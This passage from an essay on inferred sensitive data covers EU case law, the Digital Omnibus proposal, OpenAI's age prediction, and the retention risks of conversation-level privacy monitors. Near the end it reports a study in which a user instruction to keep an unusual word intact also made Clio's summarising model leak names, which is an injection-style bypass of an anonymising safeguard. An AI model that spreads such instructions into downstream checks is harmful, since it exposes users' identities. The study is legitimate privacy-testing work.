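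The Court has since gone further. Its *Lindenapotheke* judgment of October 2024 concerned online orders for medicines that only pharmacies may sell but that need no prescription. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had proposed asking whether one could infer a customer's state of health with "a certain degree of certainty". According to the law firm Härting, the Advocate General pointed out that people often buy such medicines to keep at home or for somebody else. The Court protected the orders anyway. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, reads this judgment with *OT* and a 2023 ruling against Meta, and concludes that data can "reveal" a sensitive fact without stating it.

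In effect, the Advocate General wanted a threshold and the Court chose a very low one. At a threshold as low as 5%, the inference about Robin is no longer aggregate-only. The Court's approach protects more data than a 75% threshold would, but a tester can't use it to distinguish Robin's evening from a single question about cheese. The case law is more useful for choosing which attributes to test than for deciding how much confidence to require.

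In *Russmedia* (December 2025), the Court held an online marketplace liable for unlawfully processing sensitive data in a user's listing, according to August Debouzy's *Toward A Two-Tier Liability Regime For Online Platforms?* (2025). The listing itself contained the data, so the case adds little on inference.

A leaked draft of the European Commission's "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law, would have reversed the Court's approach by giving the special protection only to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact. According to Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, facts deduced through profiling or cross-referencing would no longer have qualified automatically. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, gave the example of a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones and notices one visiting a health clinic at lunchtime. Under the draft,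 the company could have kept the inferred illness on file and used it in promotion decisions.

The Commission deleted that change before publishing the proposal in November 2025, as Mondaq reported. Anu Talus, who chairs the group of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). But the published proposal added new conditions under which organisations may use sensitive data.

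The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed on their position on 21 October 2026. They want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and to allow the use of sensitive data in biometric verification and AI training, with safeguards, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb objects to another clause, which would generally give companies a "legitimate interest" in using personal data in the context of AI, so they would not need to ask for consent. Rudl (2026) notes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that people would keep a right to object. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow, so the Court's protection of inferred facts still applies for now.

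### An inference made on purpose

OpenAI's age prediction is a good test of any rule that treats every inference as a failure. In January 2026, the company began estimating whether each ChatGPT account on its consumer plans belongs to someone under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and patterns of use over time as signals. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics users discuss.

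The system infers age from accumulated behaviour. Using ChatGPT at four in the afternoon or asking about quadratic equations once is weak evidence of a user's age, but months of both may be strong evidence. The system may classify an account as a teenager's even if the owner entered an adult's date of birth.

OpenAI estimates users' ages to protect minors. It limits graphic violence, sexual role play and content about extreme dieting on accounts that seem to belong to minors, and shows those accounts no ads. When it isn't confident about someone's age, it applies the teenage protections by default. It can accept a low threshold because it considers treating an adult as a teenager less serious than the reverse mistake. That reason wouldn't justify an advertiser acting on the same uncertain estimate.

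A misclassified adult still has to verify their age through Persona, an outside company, with a selfie or an official identity document to leave the teenage version. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. But the adult has to reveal the truth to correct the mistake, like the uninsured user in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*. Users can at least see in their settings how the system has classified them, which Kaneko and colleagues' simulated users could not. The system also stops predicting the age of users who verify that they are adults.

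A test that counted every correct inference as a failure would give this system a worse score the better it protected children. The tester should therefore record what the system did with each inference as well as whether the inference was possible. A workable rule, based on Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, is to count a failure when the inference, or an action based on it, doesn't fit the setting in which the user was writing. Marking the risky cheeses for Robin would pass, but mentioning a pregnancy to Robin's manager would fail, even if the manager had already guessed. An estimate that a user is 15 would pass when used to remove violent content and fail when used to select advertisements.

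Reasonable testers will still disagree about some cases. For example, a summary that describes Robin as "probably pregnant" may help the assistant later but harm Robin if someone steals it. Testers should publish these cases separately rather than force them into a single score.

### The monitor reads everything

A serious objection to any conversation-level check is that it has to make the inference it guards against. To warn that Robin's messages suggest a pregnancy, a program must read all of them and infer that Robin is probably pregnant. Before it ran, nobody had connected the clues scattered among the recipes and emails. Afterwards, there may be a log entry with Robin's account number and a score of 79%. Under the EU Court's approach, that entry would probably be sensitive data itself.

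A privacy monitor that inherited the retention rules of existing safety classifiers would keep the most revealing conversations longest. Mireshghallah and Li found in autumn 2025 that a flag from an automated classifier often led a company to keep a conversation longer. Anthropic could keep flagged messages for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, while users who had opted out of training could otherwise expect deletion after 30 days. OpenAI's abuse classifiers triggered retention of at least 30 days, with no fixed limit. These classifiers look for content such as violence and weapons, and the companies have reasons to keep evidence of abuse. In the example of 100,000 conversations, a privacy monitor with the same rules would keep 5,850, including 4,950 flagged by mistake.

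A company can reduce this risk by running the monitor on the user's own device. Mireshghallah and Li include minimising data locally among the measures that already work, and the small trained model in *QuasiLeak-Bench* suggests that such a monitor could be reasonably good. The monitor wouldn't expose the conversation to anyone new outside the device. However, it can't hide the conversation from an assistant that runs on the company's servers unless it changes the messages before they leave the device. Anyone who shares the device might also see the monitor's warnings.

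The monitor could also act on a score and then delete it. For example, it could have the assistant leave health out of an email and discard the score once the email is sent. This works within a session, but detecting a fact that emerges over months requires some record of earlier sessions, so the monitor can find less if the company keeps records for a shorter time. Short retention also leaves less for anyone else to find, and a company that deletes chats after a week has less need of a monitor that looks back a year. An access rule for whatever remains, like the one in *Chatrie*, would at least stop staff from browsing it freely.

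A company can do most of the work offline, using simulated users and a smaller number of consenting ones. If the test shows that the assistant keeps revealing health conditions in emails, the company can change the assistant's instructions or training for everybody, without having a program watch ordinary users for signs of illness. The consenting users' chats will also contain facts about partners and colleagues who haven't agreed to anything. An offline test can't warn Robin in the middle of a conversation, but the company can use it to find out whether such warnings would come up often enough to justify a monitor.

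Companies also study real conversations through summaries meant to leave out private details, as Anthropic does with Clio. Claude summarises each conversation, with instructions to omit names, places and other proper nouns. Clio groups similar summaries, drops groups that are too small, and has Claude describe each remaining group. Claude then rates each description from 1 (identifiable) to 5 (not identifiable), and Clio removes those below 3.

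In a study that first appeared in 2025, Pham and colleagues tested the first and last of these steps. They used real surnames and first names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as "Adomite", which looks like the mineral adamite. In their simulated conversations, a user asked Claude to paraphrase a short text containing such a name. On average, the name remained in 3.9% of the summaries. When the user added an instruction to keep the word intact, even if it looked like a typo, the figure rose to 18.2%. The instruction was meant for the assistant, but the summarising model sometimes followed it too.

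The privacy rating caught many of these leaks but not all. When the added instruction exposed an unusual name, the summary scored no worse than before about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for common names. The test cases were deliberately difficult, and a leaked name could still disappear when Clio groups the summaries. Newer models also tend to recognise more unusual names than older ones. Even so, the rates are high for information that was written out in the text.

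Robin's summary would be a harder problem. It might read: "The user asked about food for morning nausea, how to decline wine, which cheeses are pasteurised, and postponing a ski trip." It contains no names, places or other proper nouns, so it follows Clio's instructions. But it also puts all four clues together, so any reader can make the inference in a few seconds.
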